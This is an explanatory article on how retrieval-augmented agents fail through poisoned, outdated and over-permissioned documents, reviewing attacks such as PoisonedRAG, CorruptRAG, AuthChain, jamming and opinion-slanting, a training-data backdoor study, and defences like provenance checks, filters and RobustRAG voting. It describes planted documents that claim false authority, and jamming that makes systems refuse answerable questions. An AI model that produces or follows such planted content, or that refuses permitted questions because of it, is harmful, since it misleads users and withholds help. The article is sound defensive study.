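# Poisoned, outdated and over-permissioned data sources in retrieval-augmented AI agents, and human review of their outputs

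## How a retrieval-augmented agent uses documents and how its sources can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents when a request arrives and adds their text to a language model's input before the model writes its answer. The technique goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a text-writing model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. A model on its own has only what it absorbed in training, which its owner cannot easily correct or extend. A collection of documents is easier to keep current, and the paper showed that replacing the collection updated what the model could answer. Retrieval also improved accuracy. When people compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one in each pair written with retrieval and one without, they judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs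 and the other version more factual in 7.1%.

A retrieval-augmented agent is an AI system that fetches documents in this way and uses them to answer questions or to act through tools, for instance by sending an email or changing a record. Many companies want one that works with their own files, but those files were never in perfect order, and their faults carry over into the agent's answers and actions.

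Take a company assistant of this kind. An employee with six years of service asks it how much severance pay she would get if the company let her go. The assistant's retrieval store, the indexed collection of documents from which it fetches, holds four documents on the subject:

- The current policy grants two weeks' pay for each year of service, which makes twelve weeks.
- A superseded policy, in force until last year, granted one week per year, which makes six.
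- Someone has planted a page in the company wiki with a false cap of four weeks.
- A manager has saved a draft list of people the company may lay off, with a proposed payment beside each name. The folder is open to all staff, and the file has no mark of confidentiality.

The right answer is twelve weeks, and only the first document should have any part in it.

### One request, step by step

Before the employee types anything, the system splits every document into passages, which it stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's documentation for its file-search tool gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighbouring passages sharing 400. Splitting can separate a rule from the notice that it is out of date. If the word "superseded" appears only on the cover of the old severance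 policy, the passage with the one-week rule does not contain it.

A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (256 in OpenAI's default). The encoder is trained to give texts about similar things vectors that are close together. An index stores the vectors so that a search can find near neighbours quickly.

When the question arrives, the same kind of encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores the passages against it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

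s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Here q is the question, d a passage and E the encoder. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the rest of the procedure in a form that comes down to two lines:

R(q, D) = the k passages in the store D with the highest s(q, d)

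y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

F is the language model, P is its standing instructions and y is the answer. The k chosen passages enter the model's context, the text it processes before it writes. Commercial systems add refinements. OpenAI's tool, for example, rewrites the question, runs a keyword search alongside the vector search, reranks the results and passes up to 20 passages to the model. With a limit of 20, the context could easily include passages from all four severance documents.

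In the 2020 design the score had a second job. It picked the passages, and it also fixed how much each one counted:

p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(d | q) · p(y | q, d), summed over the top k passages

The first factor increases with the similarity between the passage and the question, so closer matches have more influence on the answer. In the later form that Tran and colleagues describe, the passages go into the context together and the model weighs them without an explicit rule.

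An agent can give an answer, call a tool or write to its memory. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts a model, processes the output, perhaps by calling a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. The agent can therefore enter a wrong severance figure in a payroll form. It can also save the figure in agent memory, the notes that an agent stores from earlier work and retrieves later, and use it as a source the next month. NIST also notes that the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions placed in the content it retrieves as if its user had given them.

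Researchers have studied this path unevenly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered response, and sorts 135 studies by the stage at which each intervenes. Of the 64 attack studies, 42 act before retrieval, by getting content into the store. Only four of the 56 defence studies work at that point, so most published defences act after the bad document is already in the store. The survey files each paper under one main label, and its counts do not measure how weak real systems are.

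### What the similarity score leaves out

The formula for s(q, d) uses the words of the question and the passage. It has no term for the author, the date or the person asking, though a good encoder might pick up some of this from the wording.

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested whether retrieval models can pick out true sentences from false ones. They gave twelve retrievers, and the general language models they were built from, the same multiple-choice questions. Each question offered one true sentence and three copies with a single detail changed, so random guessing would score 25%. The original language models typically scored 60–70%, while the retrievers mostly scored between 25% and 35%. The best retriever dropped from 33.3% to 26.6% when the number of sentences to choose from rose from four to a thousand. When a language model reworded the correct sentences to resemble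 the question less, two of the retrievers found only about 30% of the answers they had previously got right.

The comparison is a little unfair because retrievers are normally used to find passages on the right subject among millions, and nobody trains them to choose between near-identical ones. It is still relevant, because a competent forger would plant a near-copy of a genuine document.

Other work suggests that changing a decisive word may barely change a text's vector. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo (2026) searched for medical evidence contradicting a given claim and reports that vector search did not distinguish negated statements from plain ones. It scored 0.023 on a scale where 1 means that the right document always comes first. Sahoo's final system returned to keyword matching. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with ten groups of four near-identical documents,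 such as drug-trial results that differ mainly in the year and the measured value. The average similarity within a group was 0.977, and the search put the right document first 20% of the time. Picking one of the four at random would be right 25% of the time, though forty documents are too few to conclude much from the difference.

Similarity search also fails to reliably distinguish current information from outdated information, even when nobody has forged a document. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) explains why, using the example of a server's port number. Changing 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. On average, an update is therefore closer to the original than a restatement of the same fact is, so no similarity threshold can reliably separate the two. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested retrieval on real facts that had changed between 2010 and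 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store held the old and new versions, and each question asked for the current one. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 test questions, and keyword search did so for 59%. Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of questions with the current version first to 92.5%, provided that the dates were trustworthy. The old version usually stayed among the top five results, which the model would still receive.

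The retrieval score s(q, d) is the same whoever asks, so it cannot show whether the user has permission to read a document. Some researchers have tried to build access rules into the vectors themselves, but *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) explains that systems commonly enforce access outside them, with filters on document attributes, separate indexes or a gateway in front of the database. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) states that a top-k search on behalf of a role must return only vectors that the role may read. If all roles share one index and the system discards forbidden results after the search, most of the search effort goes into passages that the role cannot see, and too few permitted ones may remain. Giving each role its own index avoids this, but a vector shared by m roles must then be stored m times.

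Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistant describes a single organisation-wide index that shows users only content they already have access to. This check can work as intended and still show the draft layoff list to any employee, because the folder is open to all staff.

### Four questions about every passage

A high score thus leaves open whether a passage is true, whether it still applies, whether this reader may see it and whether its markings are correct. For the severance documents the answers are these:

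| Document | Is it true? | Does it still apply? | May she see it? | Is it marked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superseded policy | It was | No | Yes | Its passages have no end date |
| Planted page | No | It never did | Yes, like any wiki page | It passes for an official page |
| Draft layoff list | Perhaps, as a draft | Undecided | She should not, but the folder lets her | No, it has no label |

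The planted page is a poisoned document, one that somebody added or altered on purpose to change what the agent answers or does. If the assistant relies on this page, it will tell the employee "four weeks". A typo in the current policy could mislead her just as badly, but it would not be poisoning, and a search for signs of an attacker would probably miss it.

The superseded policy is an outdated document. It is genuine and was once correct, but its validity period, the time during which its content applies, has ended. An assistant that relies on it answers "six weeks". This error can be harder to notice than the one caused by the forged document, because anyone who checks the citation will find a real policy, issued by the personnel department, that contains the figure.

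The layoff list causes a different kind of harm, which can occur even when the assistant's answer is accurate. The assistant might give the correct twelve weeks and add that the employee's own name is on the list, with a sum next to it. The folder is an over-permissioned source, meaning one that people or agents can read without needing it for their work. The employee could have opened it herself at any time, but she didn't know it existed until the assistant retrieved the list.

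The list also lacks a sensitivity label, which marks how confidential a document is and can trigger handling rules. Microsoft explains that for some labelled content, Copilot will offer a link but no summary, so the user has to open the document elsewhere. No such rule applies to the unlabelled list. A label would still be useful if access to the folder were restricted, because the head of personnel is allowed to read the list. If she asks the assistant to draft a message to all staff, her permissions will not keep the names out of it.

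Microsoft's 2026 guidance on securing Copilot warns that unsecured data can lead to access beyond what a user's role needs, disclosure of confidential information, and out-of-date or irrelevant responses. Poisoned, outdated and over-permissioned sources need different fixes. A filter for suspicious text will let an outdated policy through because nothing in it looks suspicious. Ranking the newest document first may put a planted page at the top. Provenance, the record of where a document came from, who changed it and when, would help against both poisoned and outdated sources, but it does not restrict access to a folder that too many people can open.

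### Poisoned stores and poisoned training data

Poisoning a retrieval system's knowledge base is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into the material a model learns from. NIST distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker controls the training data or the resources that a trained model takes in while it runs, and it puts knowledge-base poisoning in the second class. The security project OWASP (2026) updated its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media, the list has separate entries for "data and model poisoning" and "vector and embedding weaknesses".

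The best-known recent poisoning result concerns training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

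Such a model keeps the flaw in its parameters, so deleting the original documents does not remove it. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data weakened the effect only slowly. A poisoned document in a retrieval store leaves the model unchanged and has an effect only when the retriever selects it. It can take effect as soon as the system has indexed it, which for the severance page means shortly after someone edits the wiki. Removing the document ends its influence, unless the agent has already copied the false figure into its memory or another document.

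### Two measures

Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the agent gives the attacker's chosen answer. If the forger of the severance page targets 20 questions and the assistant answers 13 of them with the false cap, the rate is 13/20, or 65%. Other wrong figures do not count, even though they also mislead employees. The rate does include any false-cap answers that the assistant would have given without the forged page, so a careful experiment also runs the questions on a clean store.

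Studies can use the same term for different measurements. For Souly and colleagues, the attack success rate is the share of texts with the trigger in which the model switches from English to German. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, examined 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that "protection" could mean stopping a leak, blocking a forbidden document, resisting a poisoned one or proving afterwards that somebody had used the data. Readers need to know what each of these papers counted before comparing their percentages.

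A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it wrongly blocks. If the store holds 1,000 harmless documents and 5 poisoned ones, and a filter blocks 30 harmless documents and 4 poisoned ones, its false-positive rate is only 30/1,000, or 3%. But 30 of the 34 blocked documents, almost nine in ten, are harmless, because the store holds so many more harmless documents than poisoned ones. The assistant has to answer from the remaining documents if the current severance policy is among those 30.

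## Planted documents that change an agent's answers

For the forged severance page to work, the retriever must pick it out of the whole store when an employee asks about severance. The model must then write "four weeks", even though other passages in its context may say twelve. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes these two conditions and presents an attack built to meet both. The paper was first released in 2024, and later attack papers usually compare their results with it. The attack relies on false statements that look like ordinary content and, unlike indirect prompt injection, gives the model no instructions.

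### The two conditions

An attacker plants a set of texts G in the store D. In the notation of the previous section, the two conditions for a planted text p, aimed at question q with the false answer a, are:

- Retrieval: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ G). The text is among the k passages that the retriever passes to the model.
- Generation: F(q, {p}, P) = a. The model gives the false answer when p is the only passage it has.

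Zou and colleagues also tested attacks that aim at only one of these conditions. Texts that matched the question but contained no false answer filled the model's context but succeeded on only 3% of one set of questions. Convincing false texts, written without regard to retrieval, succeeded on 69% of the same set, where the retriever picked only about half of them. They succeeded on 100% of another set because the retriever picked nearly all of them. A persuasive text on the right subject can evidently be retrieved without being tailored for it.

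The generation condition is a weaker test than it looks because it tries the text alone, whereas in use the model may also receive genuine passages. A forged page that changes the model's answer by itself could fail to do so alongside two documents that give the real policy.

### Five texts among millions

The main experiment used three public question sets, each with its own store. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts per question. The retriever passed five passages to the model. The attacker could not read the store or query the model and, in the version shown here, knew nothing about the retriever.

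| Question set | Texts in the store | Correct answers before the attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89–96% |

In a second version, the attacker knew the retriever's parameters, which changed most of the rates by less than ten points and sometimes lowered them. The eight models ranged from PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to small Llama and Vicuna models. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates are now outdated.

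The number of texts in the store, though in the millions, matters less than which five passages reach the model's context. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever chose five passages. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five chosen were planted, so the model saw hardly any genuine evidence. When the researchers repeated the test on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94–100% of the questions. Only documents that fit the question about as well as the planted texts hinder the attack, so adding unrelated ones doesn't help, however many there are.

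Passing more passages to the model makes the attack less effective, but planted passages still have a lot of influence. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell to 41% when five of the 50 passages in the context, or a tenth, were planted.

The researchers counted the attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentioned it only to reject it would count. When they read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%, so the counting method inflated the result only slightly.

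Zou and colleagues also tested more elaborate systems. Two that assess the retrieved material before relying on it gave the false answer on 73–87% and 74–78% of questions. An agent that alternates between reasoning and searching gave it on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three sets. Such an agent can search several times, using queries it writes itself, which may give the genuine passages more chances to appear.

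Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, planted texts reached the context in 0.3% of cases and changed none of the answers, so an operator who tests the assistant on a sample of everyday questions would probably see nothing wrong.

### One document instead of five

Planting five texts per question is conspicuous, and it works largely by outnumbering the genuine passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that for most of 50 questions from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. When they limited the attacker to one text per question, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 52–83% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

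In its developers' tests, the CorruptRAG attack succeeded 84–98% of the time with one planted text on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The text is written to look like an update, with the correct answer presented as old information that the false answer has replaced.

An assistant that finds both the old and the current severance policy should follow the current one. A forged page can exploit this by presenting the twelve-week rule as superseded. Further copies of the genuine rule may not help much, because the forged page already describes that rule as outdated. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a defence that adds correct knowledge to the context. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%.

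AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), also plants one document per question and relies on claimed authority. Averaged across six models, it succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, so a planted document that covers all of them has an advantage over genuine passages that each cover one.

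One experiment in the paper isolates the effect of authority. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents, and mixed false and genuine documents in different proportions. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Share of genuine documents | Model | Plain false documents | False documents that claim authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% |
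| One half | GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| Three quarters | GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| Three quarters | GPT-4o | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Competition from genuine documents nearly eliminated the false answers caused by plain falsehoods, and GPT-4o resisted these falsehoods better than GPT-3.5 did. When the planted documents claimed authority, the models still gave the false answer to almost half of the questions even with three genuine documents for each planted one, and at that ratio GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5. The models seem to have treated a document's claim to authority as evidence, although a forger can write any claim into a document.

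The same paper also tested what helps models answer correctly despite false documents. When half of the competing documents were false, models answered 79.6% of questions correctly from ordinary supporting documents, and 88.1% when each supporting document set out the whole chain of evidence. When three quarters were false, the figures were 72.8% and 83.2%. A company might therefore benefit from keeping its current severance rule on one complete page instead of spreading it across a policy, an annex and an email.

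The attack success rates reported in this literature are less exact than they look. Both papers ran the single-text version of PoisonedRAG against GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, with the same retriever and five passages in the context. Zhang and colleagues measured a 61% success rate, while *One Shot Dominance* reports 25%. The questions, the planted texts and the version of GPT-4o may all have differed. Both papers also used PoisonedRAG as a baseline that their own attacks were meant to outperform. A 20-point gap between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is more effective, unless the same study measured both.

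### Refusals and slanted answers

An attacker may only want to stop the assistant from answering. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming. They showed that planting a single document can make the system decline a question, supposedly because it lacks information or because an answer would be unsafe. A business owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or an employee to hide customer complaints. Jamming can be harder to detect than a false answer because a refusal contains no claim to fact-check, and models refuse often enough that one more looks normal.

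On six small and medium-sized open models, the planted documents blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered without them. Models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be easier to block. The authors suggest that the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to answer, which jamming exploits. The evidence on larger models is limited. In tests of ten questions each, jamming blocked three on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Documents made for one of the small models blocked at most 19% of questions on another.

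Other attacks slant an answer on a matter of opinion. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on 30 controversial topics, with a store of about 500,000 documents. They slightly altered existing documents that argued for one side so that the retriever ranked them higher, and the model then summarised a one-sided selection. Between 30% and 57% of the answers moved to the attacker's position, depending on the retriever, the model and the side. Asking the unaltered system the same question twice changed the opinion in only 7–10% of cases, so chance explains little of the effect.

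This kind of poisoning is hard to detect by looking for false statements, because the arguments in the altered documents may be reasonable. The attacker deceives by influencing which arguments reach the model.

Slanted answers also shift readers' opinions. In a controlled test by Chen and colleagues, users of the manipulated system held opinions significantly closer to the attacker's side on all three topics tested. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), which slants answers across a whole topic, gave 27 students a clean system and 27 a poisoned one, and found consistent shifts on both of its topics. *DiscourseFlip* (2026) ran a similar experiment with 81 students and also asked whether they had noticed any manipulation. Most attributions pointed to a subject other than the attacker's target. These are small groups of students, but the last result suggests that users may not catch a slanted answer themselves.

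### What an attacker needs

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can put text into the store. Their other requirements differ:

| Attack | Planted or altered documents | What else the attacker needs | Newest model attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | Five per question | The question | GPT-4 (2023) |
| CorruptRAG (Zhang and colleagues) | One per question | The question and its correct answer | GPT-4o (2024) |
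| AuthChain (*One Shot Dominance*) | One per question | The question | DeepSeek-V3-0324 (2025) |
| Jamming (Shafran and colleagues) | One per question | The exact question, and many rounds of querying and editing | GPT-4o (2024) |
| FlippedRAG (Chen and colleagues) | Three to ten per topic | The topic, and unlimited queries to the system | Llama-3-8B (2024) |

An attacker can easily add documents to a store that draws on the open web, since anyone can publish a page. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Company stores are harder to reach from outside, but Shafran and colleagues point out that they may hold customer feedback and network logs, whose content outsiders can influence. Planting a document is simplest for insiders. In the severance example, any employee who can edit the wiki can plant the page.

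*One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that its tests focus on public collections such as Wikipedia. Private stores with strict access controls, or with checks on new content, need separate study. For these stores, the published rates are a fair indication of what an insider could do, but they don't show how an outsider would gain access.

The attacker needs to foresee what people will ask, but the exact wording matters much less. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the targeted questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Rewording changed AuthChain's success rates by at most six percentage points. Some topics, such as severance pay, are easy to foresee at any company. Jamming is more demanding because it assumes the attacker knows the exact question. The jamming paper argues that many systems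 work through standard questionnaires or send fixed phrasings to the retriever.

The attack succeeds less often when a conversation precedes the question. With three rounds of related dialogue in the context, AuthChain's success rate on GPT-3.5 dropped from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, and to 54% and 57% on the other two datasets. The authors suspect that the earlier exchanges contained support for the correct answer. Most experiments ask each question without any prior conversation, so they may overstate the risk for an assistant that people talk to at length.

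Some attacks don't require the attacker to choose questions one by one. Tran and colleagues describe a method that uses a small set of shared texts to target many different questions. However, it requires the retriever's parameters, and it works only as well as the attacker's sample of questions represents what users ask.

CorruptRAG also requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because the attacker can ask the system the question before planting anything. That holds if the chatbot is public or the attacker is an employee with access to the company assistant. An outsider who can only send in customer feedback would have to find the answer elsewhere.

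Attacks that rely on repeated queries assume the attacker has more access to the system. Jamming took an average of about 160 rounds of adjustment per document, and the store must index each new version before the attacker can see its effect. Limiting queries or re-indexing only once a week would slow the attack considerably. FlippedRAG used many queries to build an imitation of the hidden retriever. Chen and colleagues also observed that, as of March 2025, ChatGPT with web search would reproduce the source text it had retrieved if asked, which gives outsiders some view of what a commercial retriever selects.

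### What a reranker changes

In most of the experiments above, the retriever's top results go straight to the model. Commercial systems often add a reranker between the two, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Reranking is slower than comparing vectors, but it accounts for much more of what a passage says.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured how well the older attacks work against such a system. They retrieved 100 candidates per question, reranked them and kept five. They had trained the reranker on ordinary examples from the same collection that included no attacks. Before reranking, they also added the question to every candidate, which removes the advantage many planted texts gain by echoing its wording.

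On Natural Questions, with five planted documents per question and a small Llama model, the reranker and the added question together cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. They cut the success rate of the simpler form of CorruptRAG from 85.8% to 3.0%, and that of a more fluent form from 85.0% to 27.2%. The share of correct answers without any attack rose slightly, from 33.4% to 37.4%, so the reranker would be worth having even if nobody planted documents. An operator who installs only a standard reranker should not count on the same protection.

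The second half of the paper removes most of this reassurance. When the researchers adapted the planted texts to what rerankers favour, without access to the reranker, the success rate on Natural Questions rose back to 63.0%. When they used the reranker's parameters to change about 1% of the characters, it reached 72.2%. The corresponding rates on MS-MARCO were lower, at 40.6% and 53.0%. A single document made with access to the parameters succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS-MARCO questions.

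A reranker thus protects well against attackers who reuse old methods, but much less against one who has prepared for it. The same may well be true of other defences that researchers have tested only on earlier attacks. The rates come from weak systems, which answered little more than a third of the Natural Questions correctly even without an attack.

### Newer models and live systems

The newest model in the table of attacks dates from March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Yang and colleagues published in 2026, but their main results are for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. None of these numbers is a reliable estimate for an assistant built on a leading model of late 2026. Such a model may detect that two passages conflict, search again or alert the user to the disagreement.

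Newer models may resist some planted documents better. When Chen and colleagues attacked their newest retriever, a 2025 model from the Qwen family, 30–40% of opinions flipped, compared with 37–57% for ANCE, a retriever from 2020. GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3.5 at dismissing plain falsehoods, but a well-made forgery gives a model little reason for doubt. GPT-4o had no such advantage when genuine documents outnumbered false ones that claimed authority, and CorruptRAG still succeeded on 84–89% of its answers.

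Tests on encyclopaedia questions may understate how easily a forged internal document would succeed. GPT-4o could resist plain falsehoods partly because it had already learned the answers in training, since the experiment used questions that an older model could answer without retrieved documents. No model has learned this company's severance policy in training, so the assistant has only the retrieved passages to rely on. Better reasoning alone cannot fix this. Even a careful new employee who found two plausible policies would want to know who issued each one, and the text of a passage is not a reliable way to tell.

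All of these rates come from test systems that researchers set up and poisoned themselves. Even FlippedRAG, whose authors examined ChatGPT's behaviour, ran its attack on a separate system with open models. For a real assistant, the chance that a given question gets a planted answer is

P(planted answer) = P(someone has planted a document for it) × P(the attack succeeds, given the document)

The experiments estimate the second factor but not the first, which depends on who can write to the store, what they would gain and whether anyone checks new pages. If planted documents targeted one question in a thousand, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time would corrupt fewer than one answer in a thousand. The risk would be higher for the employee asking about severance, because forgers target questions where they gain from a false answer.

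## Filtering, outvoting and tracing planted documents

A forged severance page does harm only if it gets into the store, reaches the model's context and outweighs the genuine passages there. Defenders can try to stop it at each stage. If they fail, they can still trace a wrong answer to the forged page and delete that page.

### Who may add documents

The simplest protection for the severance question is to let only the personnel department publish documents that the assistant treats as policy. Other employees could still edit the wiki, but the assistant would not take pay rules from it. This requires a provenance check, in which the system verifies who submitted a document before indexing or relying on it.

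Xu and colleagues describe two designs of this kind. D-RAG decentralises the provenance records and access control, so no single operator has to be trusted with them. Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from a document to the answer. A third system, RA-RAG, acts a little later and gives more weight to passages from credible sources.

Few studies focus mainly on keeping bad documents out of the store. The survey lists four defence studies under protecting the store, but two of them are about tracing bad answers afterwards, which leaves two out of 56. One likely reason is that researchers test on Wikipedia and web pages, which don't come from a known source, such as a personnel department, that could be authenticated. A company is better placed to keep bad documents out than the literature suggests, because it already knows who its employees are.

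A provenance check establishes who issued a document, so it can miss a false document from a genuine issuer. A dishonest member of the personnel department would pass the check, and so would anyone using a colleague's account. The source of the provenance record also matters, because an ordinary employee would find it hard to forge an edit log written by the wiki software but could easily put a false claim in the page itself.

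### Filters on the retrieved passages

Most published filters act after retrieval, on the handful of passages that are about to reach the model. An early idea was to look for unnatural language. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, give the usual measure, perplexity, in this form (strictly its logarithm, which puts passages in the same order):

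f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁)

R is the passage, |R| its length in words, and p the probability that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. Garbled text scores high, but planted text usually comes from a language model and reads smoothly. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) plotted the scores of clean and planted documents. The two groups overlapped considerably, so any cut-off would either miss many planted documents or block many clean ones.

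Cheng and colleagues try to rescue the idea with a filter called RAGuard. It first retrieves more passages than the model needs, which dilutes the planted ones. It then splits each passage into two halves and applies three tests:

- Do the halves differ unusually in perplexity? A smooth half joined to a rough one suggests that somebody assembled the text from parts.
- Is the perplexity of either half unusually high?
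- Is the passage unusually similar to the question?

A passage counts as "unusual" if it falls in the most extreme 2.5% of a sample of passages from the store. The first test covers both extremes and the others cover one each, so the filter may remove up to 10% of harmless passages by design. The highest-ranked passages that remain go to the model.

The paper's theorem on the minimum accuracy of the filtered system offers little reassurance. It assumes that a retrieved passage is as likely to be planted as any other passage in the store. The PoisonedRAG experiments contradict this, because five planted texts among millions filled nearly every place in the context. The bound is also weak. For k passages, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓(½ − x)²x and x is the chance that a retrieved text is planted and survives the filter. Since c is at most 1/162, the guaranteed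 accuracy with five passages is at most about 3%.

TrustRAG, a system by Zhou and colleagues, sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes the suspiciously dense one. Texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other closely, so their vectors lie close together. A single planted page may land in a cluster with genuine passages, so the filter also measures word overlap within a cluster and keeps the cluster if the overlap is low.

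The remaining passages go to a second stage. The model writes out information from its training that bears on the question, compares this with the passages, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and chooses which source to rely on for the final answer. Training helps a lot on public test questions, and the small Llama model in these tests answered 70% of the Natural Questions correctly with no documents. It would not supply the details of a company's private severance policy. Training also does not fully explain TrustRAG's accuracy, which was still 66–71% under attack on HotpotQA, where the same model answered only 38% correctly without documents.

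Later filters combine several signals. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) clusters the passages with a different encoder from the retriever's, checks whether a passage's opening repeats the question, and optionally has a language model compare each passage with its own knowledge. Against PoisonedRAG, the filter cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. TrustRAG without its second stage did about as well on the first two datasets and worse on the third, at 20%.

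The researchers also tested attackers who knew the filter's design but not its settings. The rate on Natural Questions was then 32%. Running the language-model check on every request reduced it to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question. They did not test attackers who knew more, which they call their most important remaining gap.

### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary assistant puts all the passages into one context, where a single planted passage can affect how the model interprets the others. RobustRAG, the system Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, instead has the model answer the question separately from each passage (or small group of passages) and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer generated from it but not the others.

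This makes it possible to prove something about every attack, including ones nobody has invented. Let k be the number of retrieved passages and k′ the largest number that an attacker can insert among them. For a given question, the defence is τ-robust if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the attacker can bring about,

where a is the correct answer and M scores a response against it. For a question with a short answer, M is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, so τ = 1 means that no choice of k′ inserted passages can produce a wrong answer. The attacker may know everything about the system and write anything at all.

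For multiple-choice questions, the proof relies on counting votes. When k′ planted passages enter the top k, they push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving k − k′ genuine passages. If the top answer among these leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, it wins even if the runner-up gets all k′ planted votes.

Suppose the employee asks a question about severance that has a fixed list of possible answers, and the assistant retrieves six passages on the subject. At most one is planted, so at least five are genuine.

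| Votes from the five genuine passages | Lead | Worst result with one planted vote | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve weeks: 3; six weeks: 1; no answer: 1 | 2 | 3 to 2 for twelve weeks | Yes |
| Twelve weeks: 2; six weeks: 1; no answer: 2 | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |

In the second row, the forger does best by voting for the superseded rule, because the false cap of four weeks would still lose by two votes to one. An outdated document can therefore use up the margin that the guarantee depends on. The position is worse with the four documents of the original example. One current policy, one old policy and one planted page give one vote each, so separating them achieves nothing.

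Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "twelve weeks" and "a payment of 12 weeks' salary" can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. To certify a question, the researchers sort the keywords into those that will remain whatever the attacker does, those that cannot remain, and those the attacker can either keep or remove. They run the model on every possible combination of keywords the attacker can control and take the worst answer. If there are too many combinations, they count the question as unprotected. Another version adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate passages, which works because a single passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

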